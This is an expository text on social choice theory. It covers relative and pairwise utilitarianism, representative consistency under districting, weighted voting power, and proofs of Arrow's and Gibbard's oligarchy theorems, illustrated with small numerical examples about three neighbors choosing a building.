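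The result also leaves room for a dictator on a set of options. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each either get a banana or don't, which makes eight possible outcomes, and each cares only about their own banana. Their weights are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Utilities are individualistic and the group satisfies strong Pareto, so nobody is a dictator over lotteries. But if the group compares only outcomes without chance, Ana's banana counts for 0.7 and the other two for at most 0.3 together, so the group always prefers an outcome where she gets a banana to one where she doesn't. Ben and Cal can outweigh her only when chance is involved. For example, the group prefers a guaranteed banana for each of them, worth 0.3, to a 40 percent chance of a banana for Ana, worth 0.28.

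## Setting the weights from the preferences themselves

The thresholds for a dictator on a set of options assumed that everyone's utilities run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. If a group uses that scale and weights all its members equally, none of them can reach the threshold. Each of n members has a 1/n share of the weight, which is at most a half, and the threshold is never below a half. The scale comes from the members' own preferences, so the group doesn't need a separate measure of how well off they are.

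### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. It replaces person i's utility for x with

(uᵢ(x) − lowest uᵢ) / (highest uᵢ − lowest uᵢ)

and adds up the results. Someone who is indifferent between all the options gets 0 for each of them. Subtracting the lowest utility shifts every total equally, so the rule amounts to a weighted sum in which each person's weight is one over their range. In the original profile the ranges are 10 for Ana, 8 for Ben and 10 for Cal.

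| | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Cal | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.35 | 2 |

If we multiply Ben's utilities by 3, his range grows from 8 to 24 and his weight falls from 1/8 to 1/24, so the table stays the same. Because the weights adjust to the units, the rule satisfies scale invariance even though all three people have positive weights.

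The price is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose two people have these utilities for x, y and z:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Person 1, scaled | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Person 2, scaled | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The group prefers x to y. Person 1 then learns something terrible about z, and z's utility for person 1 falls from 5 to −90. This increases the range of person 1's utilities from 10 to 100.

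| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, scaled | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Person 2, scaled | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0 |

The group now prefers y, by 1.9 to 1.4, though nobody's view of x and y has changed and z came last both times. Person 1 still prefers x to y by 10 of the original units, but each unit counts for a tenth as much as before. So a person can lose influence over one choice by strongly disliking another option.

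Even an option that nobody would choose can have this effect, since x is better than z for both people in both cases. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces the observation that such dominated options matter back to Arrow's 1951 book. It also discusses a measure that sets the scale using only the Pareto frontier, the options that can't be improved on for one person without making another worse off. In the example, these are x, y and the lotteries between them. On this scale, x and y each get a total of 1, wherever person 1 puts z.

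### Which options should set the scale

It isn't obvious that z should be irrelevant. Peitler and Schlag discuss Pearce's example of five children who face a choice between x and y. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x. To see how little the extra toy matters to them, we have to compare it with something else, such as their own deaths, even if no proposed option involves them dying.

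Suppose the extra toy is worth 0.001 on a scale from death (0) to the best possible outcome (1). Then x totals 4, and y totals 4 × 0.999 plus nearly 1 for the fifth child, or almost 5. But if we set the scale using only x and y, each of the four children has 1 for x and 0 for y, the fifth has 0 for x and 1 for y, and x wins by 4 to 1.

Peitler and Schlag treat these as two different rules. One sets the scale using the options available now, called the menu, and the other uses every option that could become available. The rules are distinguished by an assumption in Arrow's framework that Peitler and Schlag call menu independence. It requires that removing options from the menu not change the ranking of those that remain. Their version of independence of irrelevant alternatives allows the ranking of x and y to depend on z only if z is on the menu.

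Both rules satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity and give the group expected utility preferences. Scaling by the menu keeps independence but weakens menu independence, while scaling by all possible options keeps menu independence but weakens independence. In each case, the weakened condition still covers options that are "comparable" to the others, meaning that each person is indifferent between the option and some lottery over the others. Such an option lies inside everyone's range, so moving or removing it can't change the scale. Peitler and Schlag prove that each rule is the only one that meets its conditions, provided the number of possible options is at least twice the number of people plus four.

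An example of Sen's gives a reason for letting the menu matter too. A dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. For the children, though, the menu gives the wrong scale. Using all possible options gives a better answer, but somebody then has to decide which options count as possible, and in the example with x, y and z that decision could determine the winner.

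### Axioms for the scale from 0 to 1

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that this rule is the only one that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which now lets the group's preferences depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another.

Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives a small example of why one might want this. One person has utility 1 for option f and 0 for option g, the other has the reverse, and both have utility α for option h. Each person's ranking is the same for every α between 0 and 1, so Arrow's condition requires the group ranking to stay the same too. But h looks like a poor compromise if α is 0.01 and a very good one if it is 0.99. Under relative utilitarianism, f and g total 1 each and h totals 2α, so h moves from last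 place to first as α passes one half.

Dhillon and Mertens keep a weaker condition, independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everybody finds exactly as good. If people change their minds about a redundant option and it remains redundant, the group's ranking of the others must not change. In the example with x, y and z, z isn't redundant, because the coin toss between x and y that person 1 finds exactly as good as z is worth 7 to person 2, who values z at 0. The condition therefore allows z to affect the ranking of x and y.

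Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They infer how a planner trades one person off against another from the planner's choices, which are assumed to satisfy strong Pareto and expected utility. For example, suppose the planner is indifferent to a change that lowers Ana's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst by 10 percentage points and raises Ben's by 20. If each person's utility is scaled from 0 to 1, the planner gives Ana twice Ben's weight. Three axioms together require all the weights on this scale to be equal.

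- Separability: the ratio between two people's weights depends only on the preferences of those two.
- Invariance: the ratios stay the same when one person changes their mind about a redundant option, in a case where everyone else is indifferent between that option and the two that surround it in the person's ranking.
- Anonymity: the planner treats people alike.

Without separability, a planner could protect minorities by giving extra weight to people whose preferences differ from everyone else's. With it, we can choose the weights so that each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences. To see why, let a, b and c be the weights of Ana, Ben and Cal. The ratios b/a, c/b and a/c always multiply to 1. If only Ana's preferences change, c/b stays the same, so the changes in b/a and a/c must cancel out. The change in b/a can't depend on Cal's preferences, and the change in a/c can't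 depend on Ben's, so both depend only on Ana's. The argument needs at least three people, because with two the axiom has no content.

A planner could still be paternalistic and give less weight to people with bad taste, but Invariance rules this out. Invariance applies directly only when the other people are indifferent between the three options concerned, but Ana's weight no longer depends on the others' preferences, so the result holds in general. We can then turn any of her preferences into any other by moving one option at a time. Börgers and Choo go from utilities of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 to utilities of 0.1, 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 in five steps. They raise the third option to 1 before lowering the first, so that some option always has a utility of 1. Her weight stays the same at each step, so it is the same for all her possible preferences. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

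The proof covers only profiles that satisfy independent prospects. Börgers and Choo also need more than six options per person to construct a suitable set of profiles. They remark that there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens, but the theorem does not cover a town choosing between three buildings.

Relative utilitarianism also has a discontinuity. Suppose Ana's utilities for the library, the park and the pool are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1. For any small ε > 0, the group ranks lotteries by their chance of the park, but at ε = 0 it is indifferent between all of them. Dhillon and Mertens therefore use a more complicated notion of continuity. Börgers and Choo point out that without it, Dhillon and Mertens's other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many others share their preferences.

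Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive equal weights from a single profile. They add one axiom to the version of Harsanyi's theorem that assumes strong Pareto and independent prospects. The axiom requires the group to be indifferent if only Ana and Ben care about a choice and Ana gains as much on the scale from 0 to 1 as Ben loses. If the gain and the loss are both 0.3, and a and b are Ana's and Ben's weights, then 0.3a = 0.3b, so the weights are equal. Independent prospects guarantee that every two people face such a choice. D'Aspremont and Mongin had thought it impossible to derive equal weights without a condition that connects different profiles.

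Nothing in the preferences makes Ana's 0.3 equal to Ben's, and Karni and Weymark describe equating them as a normative judgment. It means treating everyone as if they had the same capacity for well-being. The distance from worst to best is 1 for both Ana and Ben, even if Ana finds all the buildings pleasant and Ben, who uses a wheelchair, could enter only one of them. Relative utilitarianism therefore compares people's well-being, even though it needs no outside measurement of it.

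### Scaling by variance

Instead of using the range, we could divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so that everyone's utilities have a variance of 1. This also cancels out any change of unit, but it has the same problem with z. In the original example, person 1's advantage for x over y is 2.45 standard deviations and person 2's advantage for y over x is 1.46. When z falls to −90, person 1's advantage shrinks to 0.22 and y wins.

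With many options, a single extreme one has less effect on the variance. Suppose someone has utility 10 for 50 options and 0 for another 50. If one of the zeros falls to −90, the range grows from 10 to 100, and a weight based on the range falls to a tenth of its original value. The standard deviation grows from 5 to about 10.7, so a weight based on the standard deviation falls only to about 47 percent.

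However, the variance depends on how many options there are of each kind. Suppose Ana cares only about getting the library and Ben only about getting the park. If the options are the library, the park and the pool, the library and the park tie under both methods. Now add a fourth option, a copy of one of these buildings in a different color, where the color doesn't matter to Ana or Ben.

| Fourth option | Ana's gain from the library over the park | Ben's gain from the park over the library | Winner by variance | Winner by range |
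|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the library | 2 | 2.31 | park | tie |
| Copy of the park | 2.31 | 2 | library | tie |

The gains in the table are in standard deviations. The copy is redundant in both rows, so variance scaling violates independence of redundant alternatives. Anyone who can add a second version of a proposal to the list can change the weights. We could prevent this by calculating the variance from a fixed probability for each option, but then somebody has to choose those probabilities.

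Whichever scale people adopt, it matters that they adopt the same one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows this for cases where each person makes separate decisions and the effects add up. Suppose Ana maximizes a weighted sum that gives her own utility 0.7 and Ben's 0.3, while Ben gives his own 0.7 and Ana's 0.3. Each can take an action that raises their own utility by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. By their own weights, the action is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so both take it and both end up with −1. If they both used equal weights, neither would act, and both would be better off.

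### Pairwise utilitarianism

Changing the scale cannot restore independence as long as both the individuals and the group have expected utility preferences. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, review several results that extend Arrow's theorem to this case. One of them, from Kalai and Schmeidler (1977), uses a weaker form of independence, under which the group's preferences over lotteries on a set of options may depend on all the members' preferences over those lotteries. There is still a dictator when there are at least four options.

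Brandl and Brandt keep this version of independence and drop expected utility. They allow intransitive preferences, as long as these are continuous, are preserved when lotteries are mixed, and satisfy a technical symmetry condition. Such preferences can be represented by a number φ(x, y) for each pair of options, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). For lotteries p and q, φ(p, q) is the average of φ(x, y) when we draw x from p and y independently from q. The person prefers p to q if this average is positive. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

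In another special case, called pairwise comparison preferences, φ(x, y) is always 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the person prefers x, is indifferent or prefers y. Someone with these preferences prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better result. If Ana ranks the library first, the park second and the pool last, she prefers a lottery with a 51 percent chance of the library and a 49 percent chance of the pool to the park for certain, because it has a 51 percent chance of giving her something better. Her preferences over lotteries depend only on how she ranks the three options, not on whether the park is nearly as good as the library or hardly better than the pool.

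With four options such preferences can form a cycle even for one person. Suppose someone ranks four options A, B, C, D and considers three lotteries:

- p gives C for certain.
- q gives A with probability 0.4 and D with probability 0.6.
- r gives B with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4.

Lottery p beats q with probability 0.6, since C is better than D. Lottery q beats r when q gives A, which has probability 0.4, and loses when q gives D and r gives B, which has probability 0.36. Lottery r beats p with probability 0.6. The person therefore prefers p to q, q to r and r to p. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people choose this way.

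Their first theorem concerns which preferences can be aggregated. It assumes at least four options, strong Pareto, anonymity, independence, and a rich enough set of possible preferences. For example, the set must treat all options alike and contain the reverse of every preference in it. Under these assumptions, everyone must have pairwise comparison preferences. If individuals and the group must instead have expected utility preferences, anonymous aggregation is possible only when nobody assigns more than two different utilities, as when voters approve or disapprove of each candidate.

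The second theorem assumes at least five options and a rich set of pairwise comparison preferences. A rule satisfies strong Pareto and independence only if it adds up the members' φ with fixed positive weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and Brandl and Brandt call the result pairwise utilitarianism. For any two options, the sum is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, so the rule agrees with majority voting.

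Positive weights rule out a dictator here only if we include lotteries among the options. Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.9 and Ben 0.1. Every strict preference between two buildings counts as 1, so Ana decides every comparison of buildings unless she is indifferent, as would anyone with a weight above one half. But she prefers the 51 percent lottery to the park by only 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. If Ben likes the park best, his preference counts as 1. Ana's weighted preference is then 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and Ben's is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the group chooses the park.

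### The best lottery in a majority cycle

Suppose the rankings of three people produce the cycle in Arrow's puzzle about majority voting: the library beats the park, the park beats the pool and the pool beats the library, each by two votes to one. Let a lottery give the library, the park and the pool with probabilities a, b and c. Its results against the three buildings are:

- against the library: c − b
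- against the park: a − c
- against the pool: b − a

A best lottery must not lose to any building, so none of these numbers can be negative. Since they add up to zero, all three must be zero, which means a, b and c are each one third. This lottery ties with each building, and every other lottery loses to at least one.

The probabilities are unequal when the majorities are unequal. Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates dividing a national budget, who can choose any mixture of four proposals, A, B, C and D. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. D loses to A and C by 80 votes each and beats B by 10. A mixture of A, B and C with shares a, b and c has a margin of 10c − 40b votes against A, 40a − 10c against B and 10b − 10a against C. All three margins are zero when a and b are equal and c is four times as large as either, so the best mixture is one sixth A,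 one sixth B and two thirds C. It beats D easily, and withdrawing D wouldn't change it. If A, B and C give education 40, 30 and 20 percent of the budget, the mixture gives it 25 percent.

Preferences of the kind that Brandl and Brandt allow always have a best element in a closed set of options that includes all mixtures. Brandl and Brandt therefore argue that rational choice doesn't require transitivity. The argument works for probabilities. It also works for money if the delegates value mixtures in the required way, which excludes diminishing returns to spending on a department. It doesn't apply to a town that has to choose one building and refuses to draw lots. The theorem also depends on the weaker version of independence. If the group's preference between any two lotteries had to depend only on how the members rank those two, no rule would satisfy the conditions.

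### Aggregating in two stages

Many groups make decisions through districts that send representatives to a legislature. In *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, John Mori (2026) asks whether a rule can give the same result however we draw the districts. (He is not the Osamu Mori who studied dictatorship in Harsanyi's theorem.) The rule first combines the preferences within each district. Every member then adopts their district's combined preferences, and the same rule combines these across the whole group. A rule satisfies representative consistency, a condition Christopher Chambers introduced in 2008, if this always gives the same outcome as combining everyone's original preferences at once.

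Relative utilitarianism fails this test with three people, one of whom is indifferent.

| | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If they decide together, the group is indifferent. But if Ana and Ben form a district, its preferences are Ana's, so two people have her preferences in the second stage. The totals become 2, 1½ and 1, and the library wins. If Ben shares a district with Cal instead, the pool wins.

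The rescaling causes the problem. If utilities had a common unit, we could give each member of the first district the district's average utilities, which are ½ for the library, ¼ for the park and 0 for the pool. Two people with these utilities have the same total as Ana and Ben had, so the group would still be indifferent. Relative utilitarianism rescales the average to 1, ½ and 0, so Ben's indifference no longer weakens Ana's preference. Pairwise utilitarianism fails in the same example, because Ana and Ben together again have Ana's preferences.

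John Mori proves that no rule satisfies both representative consistency and strong Pareto when people have expected utility preferences over lotteries on three or more options. Suppose Ana cares only about getting the library, Ben cares only about getting the park, and Cal is indifferent. Let r be the preferences the rule gives to Ana and Ben as a pair.

1. Put Ana and Ben in one district. Both adopt r, and Cal is indifferent. By strong Pareto, the group's preferences are r.
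2. Put Ana and Cal in one district instead. By strong Pareto, Cal adopts Ana's preferences. The outcome can't depend on the districts, so the group's preferences are still r when Cal, too, cares only about the library.
3. Starting from this new profile, put Ana and Ben in one district again. They adopt r, Cal wants the library, and the outcome must still be r.
4. By strong Pareto, r ranks both the library and the park above the pool. So under r, some chance of the library, with the pool otherwise, is exactly as good as some chance of the park. Ana and Ben, who have adopted r, are indifferent between these lotteries, and Cal prefers the one with the library. Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer it too, but r is indifferent.

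The conflict disappears under weak Pareto unless we also require anonymity and neutrality (the rule doesn't favor any option by name). John Mori shows that these four conditions are incompatible. The proof for three people and three options starts from a cycle. Let p, q and s be preferences with utilities of (1, 0, −1), (0, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 0) for the library, the park and the pool.

1. If three people have the preferences p, q and s, moving each building one place around the cycle only exchanges the three people's preferences. By anonymity and neutrality, the group is indifferent.
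2. Put the people with q and s in one district. By Harsanyi's theorem with weak Pareto, the outcome at each stage is a weighted sum. The three lists cancel out only in equal amounts, so the district must have the preferences q + s = (−1, 0, 1), the reverse of p. One person with p and two with its reverse therefore produce indifference.
3. In that group, put the person with p and one opponent in a district. By symmetry, the district is indifferent between the library and the pool. The other opponent is not, so for the whole group to be indifferent, that person must have no weight, and the district must be indifferent between all three buildings.
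4. Now suppose three people have q, the reverse of q and the reverse of p. The first two form an indifferent district, just as in step 3, so the group is indifferent again. But if the last two form a district, then by the reasoning in step 2 they adopt s. One person with q and two with s therefore produce indifference, although all three prefer the pool to the library. This violates weak Pareto.

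If we give up anonymity, a simple rule passes. A hierarchical dictatorship puts everyone in a fixed order and gives each group the preferences of its highest-ranked member. If Ana comes first, her district adopts her preferences, and she is still highest-ranked in the second stage, whatever the other districts decide. The rule satisfies weak Pareto, since any preference everyone shares is also Ana's, and it doesn't favor any option. But it makes her a strong dictator, so it violates strong Pareto.

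A lexical dictatorship would break the dictator's ties, but the group's choice could then depend on how people are divided into districts. For example, say the order is Ana, Ben, Cal, and Ana is indifferent between the library and the park. Ben prefers the park and Cal the library. The whole group chooses the park because Ben breaks Ana's tie. If Ana and Cal form a district, Cal breaks her tie instead, so the district prefers the library. Ana adopts that preference, and the group chooses the library because she is first in the order.

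If we give up neutrality instead, we can have a rule without a dictator. We can rank all possible preferences in a fixed order and give each group the highest-ranked preference that any member holds. With two options, such a rule can keep the status quo whenever any member prefers it.

### Which of Arrow's conditions each rule gives up

The table compares the rules. Independence "applied to sets" is the weaker version that Brandl and Brandt use.

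| Rule | Preferences allowed | Ordering | Pareto | Independence | Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism, scaled by all possible options | expected utility | yes | strong | no | no |
| Relative utilitarianism, scaled by the menu | expected utility | a separate ranking for each menu | strong | for the menu as a whole | no |
| Pairwise utilitarianism | pairwise comparison | can be cyclic | strong | applied to sets | no |
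| Hierarchical dictatorship | expected utility | yes | weak | yes | yes |

Relative and pairwise utilitarianism both scale each person's utilities so that the largest possible difference is 1, then add them. They can disagree when a majority has a weak preference. Suppose Ana and Ben have utilities of 1 for the library, 0.9 for the park and 0 for the pool, while Cal has 0, 1 and 0. Relative utilitarianism chooses the park by 2.8 to 2, while pairwise utilitarianism chooses the library by two votes to one. The only evidence that Ana and Ben's preference for the library over the park is weak is how they compare both with the pool. If we remove the pool and rescale, they have 1 for the library and 0 for the park, and relative utilitarianism also chooses the library by 2 to 1.

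## Weighted voting: cycles, vetoes and ruling groups

If there are only two options and each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, adding up utilities amounts to counting votes, because everyone with a preference gives one point to the option they like better. With unequal weights, the count becomes a weighted vote. A group with more than two options can hold such a vote on every pair. Each vote ignores the other options and how strongly people feel, so the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and needs no units of utility. But the results may not form a ranking.

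Under weighted majority rule, the group strictly prefers x to y if the voters who prefer x have more weight than those who prefer y, and is indifferent if the two sides have equal weight. Under a quota rule, the group strictly prefers x to y only if the voters who prefer x have at least a certain weight, the quota, which is more than half the total. If neither side reaches the quota, the group is indifferent. A winning coalition is a set of voters with enough weight that the group strictly prefers x to y whenever they all do.

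### Weight is not power

Suppose three voters have weights of 49, 49 and 2, and the quota is 51. Any two of them reach the quota and nobody reaches it alone, so the rule is the same as a simple majority, and the voter with 2 percent of the weight has as much influence as each of the others. If the quota rises to 52, that voter loses all influence, because 49 + 2 is no longer enough and the two large voters win whenever they agree. At a quota of 99, a winning coalition must include all three.

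*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) defines the usual voter roles in terms of winning coalitions. A vetoer belongs to every winning coalition. A null player belongs to no minimal winning coalition, meaning one that would lose if any member left. A dictator wins alone, and no coalition can win without the dictator.

Luxembourg was a null player in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community when the Community began in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A resolution needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries in favor had exactly 11 votes, but their votes always added up to an even number.

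de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026), in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, describe the opposite problem in Ontario County, New York. Courts in the state require a representative's voting power, not weight, to match the population represented. The usual measure, named after John Banzhaf, is the probability that a representative's vote decides the outcome if everyone else votes yes or no at random. For votes that need three quarters of the weight, the best weights that a search algorithm found gave the Town of Victor 26.5 percent, although it has only 14.1 percent of the population. Nothing can pass without Victor, because the other towns have less than 75 percent between them. Yet Victor's share of power on Banzhaf's measure is close to its share of the population.

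A veto lets a voter block proposals but not pass them. At the International Monetary Fund, some decisions need 85 percent of the votes. The United States holds 17.5 percent, which is enough for a veto, but de Raaij and colleagues cite an estimate that this gives it only 6.5 percent of the power on Banzhaf's measure.

### Why weighted majorities produce cycles

Suppose there are at least three options and every voter has a strict ranking. If one voter has more than half the weight, weighted majority rule produces that voter's ranking, however many options there are. (The thresholds for summed utilities rose with the number of options because a voter's preference could be weak.) If nobody has more than half, some profile makes the group's preferences intransitive.

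To find one, we first divide the voters into three blocs, none with more than half the weight. Line the voters up in any order and add their weights until the running total first exceeds half. The voter who takes it past half is bloc 2, the voters before that one are bloc 1, and those after are bloc 3. Bloc 1 has at most half the weight because the total had not yet passed half. Bloc 2 is a single voter, so it has at most half. Bloc 3 has less than half. Now give the blocs these rankings:

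| Bloc | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | library, park, pool |
| 2 | park, pool, library |
| 3 | pool, library, park |

Only bloc 2 prefers the park to the library, so the group ranks the library at least as high as the park. Only bloc 1 prefers the library to the pool, so the group ranks the pool at least as high as the library. If the group's ranking were transitive, the pool would rank at least as high as the park. But only bloc 3 prefers the pool to the park, and it has less than half the weight, so the group strictly prefers the park.

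The argument covers ties, but the kind of failure depends on them. In these examples, Ana is bloc 1, Ben is bloc 2 and Cal is bloc 3.

| Weights (Ana, Ben, Cal) | Library against park | Park against pool | Pool against library |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| (½, ½, 0) | ½ to ½ | 1 to 0 | ½ to ½ |

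With weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), each building strictly beats the next and the group has no best option.

With weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the group prefers the library to the park and the park to the pool, but is indifferent between the library and the pool. These weights can't produce a cycle of strict preferences, because the group never strictly prefers an option to one that Ana ranks higher, and her own preferences have no cycle.

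With weights (½, ½, 0), the group strictly prefers one option to another only if Ana and Ben both do. Its strict preferences are therefore always transitive, but its indifference isn't. The group is indifferent between the pool and the library and between the library and the park, but it prefers the park to the pool.

Adding a fourth option does not always produce a winner. Suppose everyone ranks an empty site immediately below the pool. With weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the library beats the park, the park beats the pool, the pool beats the empty site and the empty site beats the library. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that every method satisfying Arrow's conditions other than transitivity has a profile for which the group's preferences form a cycle through all the options, with at least one of the preferences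 strict. No option can beat all the others in such a cycle, whereas a cycle of only three could leave a fourth option that beats them all.

### A proof of Arrow's theorem

The argument with three blocs relies on adding weights. A similar argument about which coalitions can determine the group's preference proves Arrow's theorem for methods without weights. A coalition is decisive for x over y if the group strictly prefers x to y whenever all the coalition's members do. It is decisive if this holds for every pair of options. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits this idea to Arrow and a weaker one, almost decisiveness, to Sen. A coalition is almost decisive for x over y if the group strictly prefers x to y whenever all the members prefer x and everyone else prefers y.

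Assume that there are at least three options and that the method satisfies universal domain, weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

1. A coalition C that is almost decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose C is almost decisive for x over y. Let its members rank x, y, z in that order, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. The group prefers x to y because C is almost decisive, and y to z by weak Pareto, so it prefers x to z. We haven't said how the outsiders rank x against z, and by independence no other preferences matter to this comparison. So C is decisive for x over z. Similarly, if C's members rank z, x, y and everyone else puts x below both z and y, C turns out to be decisive for z over y. By replacing one option at a time, we can reach every pair.

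2. If C and D are decisive, the people who belong to both form a decisive coalition. Consider these rankings:

| Members of | Ranking |
|---|---|
| both C and D | x, z, y |
| C only | y, x, z |
| D only | z, y, x |
| neither | y, x, z |

Everyone in C prefers x to z and everyone in D prefers z to y, so the group prefers x to z and z to y, and therefore x to y. Only the people in both C and D prefer x to y themselves, which makes them almost decisive and, by step 1, decisive. At least one person must belong to both coalitions, since otherwise the group would prefer x to y when everyone prefers y to x.

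3. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. If the group is finite, we can apply step 2 repeatedly to find the people who belong to every decisive coalition. These people, whom we can call O, are themselves a decisive coalition, and no smaller coalition is decisive.

4. Suppose O has more than one member, and divide it into two parts, A and B. Let A's members rank x, y, z, let B's rank z, x, y, and let everyone outside O rank y, z, x. All of O prefers x to y, so the group does too. If the group prefers x to z, A is almost decisive, because nobody else has that preference. If not, the group ranks z at least as high as x. Since x is above y, z is also above y, and B is almost decisive because only its members prefer z to y. Either way, step 1 gives a decisive coalition smaller than O, which is impossible. So O has only one member, who is a dictator.

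The rankings in step 4 form the same cycle that made weighted majority rule fail. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents the proof in terms of ultrafilters, which are families of sets that count as large. Konieczny (2013), in *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory*, gives a short definition that connects the two arguments. A family of coalitions is an ultrafilter if, however we divide the group into three blocs, exactly one bloc belongs to the family. With a dictator, that bloc is the one containing the dictator. If nobody has more than half the weight, the coalitions with more than half are not an ultrafilter, because we can divide the group into three blocs, none of which has more than half.

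Step 3 requires a finite society. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) reviews results showing that Arrow's conditions don't imply a dictator in an infinite society, where decisive coalitions can keep shrinking without reaching one person.

### Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

Steps 1 to 3 combine only strict preferences. Step 4 also combines indifference with strict preference: if the group is indifferent between z and x and prefers x to y, it must prefer z to y. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed to escape Arrow's theorem by dropping the assumption that a group's indifference is transitive. Gibbard answered this proposal in a seminar paper. *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper* (Weymark, 2014) reports that he wrote it for a seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Amartya Sen taught in 1968–69.

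Without step 4, O may have several members. They still get their way when they all agree, and each of them also has a veto. Suppose Ana belongs to O and prefers x to y, but the group prefers y to x. Keep everyone's preferences between x and y, and add an option z that Ana ranks between x and y and everyone else ranks above both. By weak Pareto, the group prefers z to y. It still prefers y to x, so it prefers z to x. Ana prefers x to z and everyone else prefers z to x, so the others are almost decisive and, by step 1, decisive. But every decisive coalition includes all of O, and this one leaves out Ana, so the group can't prefer y to x.

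*Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) proves that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its indifference need not be, Arrow's other conditions imply an oligarchy. Gibbard called it a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions.

Oligarchies keep the group's strict preferences transitive if the group is indifferent whenever the oligarchs disagree. Suppose all the oligarchs prefer x to y and y to z. Each then prefers x to z, so the group does too. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, obtain similar results for many relations besides preferences, such as the links between arguments in a debate. Under one set of conditions, the group always accepts exactly the links that every member of some fixed coalition accepts. Under slightly stronger conditions, only dictatorships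 are possible.

Under weighted majority rule, the weights (½, ½, 0) make Ana and Ben an oligarchy, although the same weights in a sum of utilities gave neither of them a veto. Any oligarchy with more than one member under this rule must consist of two people with half the weight each, because a veto requires at least half the weight.

If the rule also has to satisfy anonymity, everyone is an oligarch. Sen introduced this rule, and Duddy and Piggins (2016) illustrate it in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* with a profile that we can apply to the three buildings. Ana ranks the library first, the park second and the pool last. Ben ranks them park, library, pool, and Cal ranks them library, pool, park. All three prefer the library to the pool, so the group does too. Ben vetoes ranking the library above the park, and Cal vetoes ranking the park above the pool, so the group is indifferent between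 the two options in each of these pairs.

A group can avoid intransitive indifference by leaving some pairs unranked instead. Duddy and Piggins report that John Weymark proved in 1984 that this also leads to an oligarchy, whose disagreements leave options unranked rather than tied. Suppose Ana and Ben are oligarchs who disagree about x and z, with Ana preferring x. Suppose there is also an option y that Ana ranks between x and z and everyone else ranks below both. All the oligarchs prefer x to y, so the group does too. If the group were indifferent between x and z, transitivity would require it to prefer z to y, but Ana prefers y to z and can veto that. The group must therefore leave x and z unranked.

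### Vetoes without an oligarchy

Quota rules can separate the two powers of an oligarchy. Suppose a fourth neighbor, Dee, joins the vote, and the weights are 0.4 each for Ana and Ben and 0.1 each for Cal and Dee.

| Quota | Minimal winning coalitions | Who has a veto | Oligarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Ana and Ben; Ana, Cal and Dee; Ben, Cal and Dee | nobody | none |
| 0.8 | Ana and Ben | Ana, Ben | Ana and Ben |
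| 0.9 | Ana, Ben and Cal; Ana, Ben and Dee | Ana, Ben | none |
| 1 | all four | everyone | all four |

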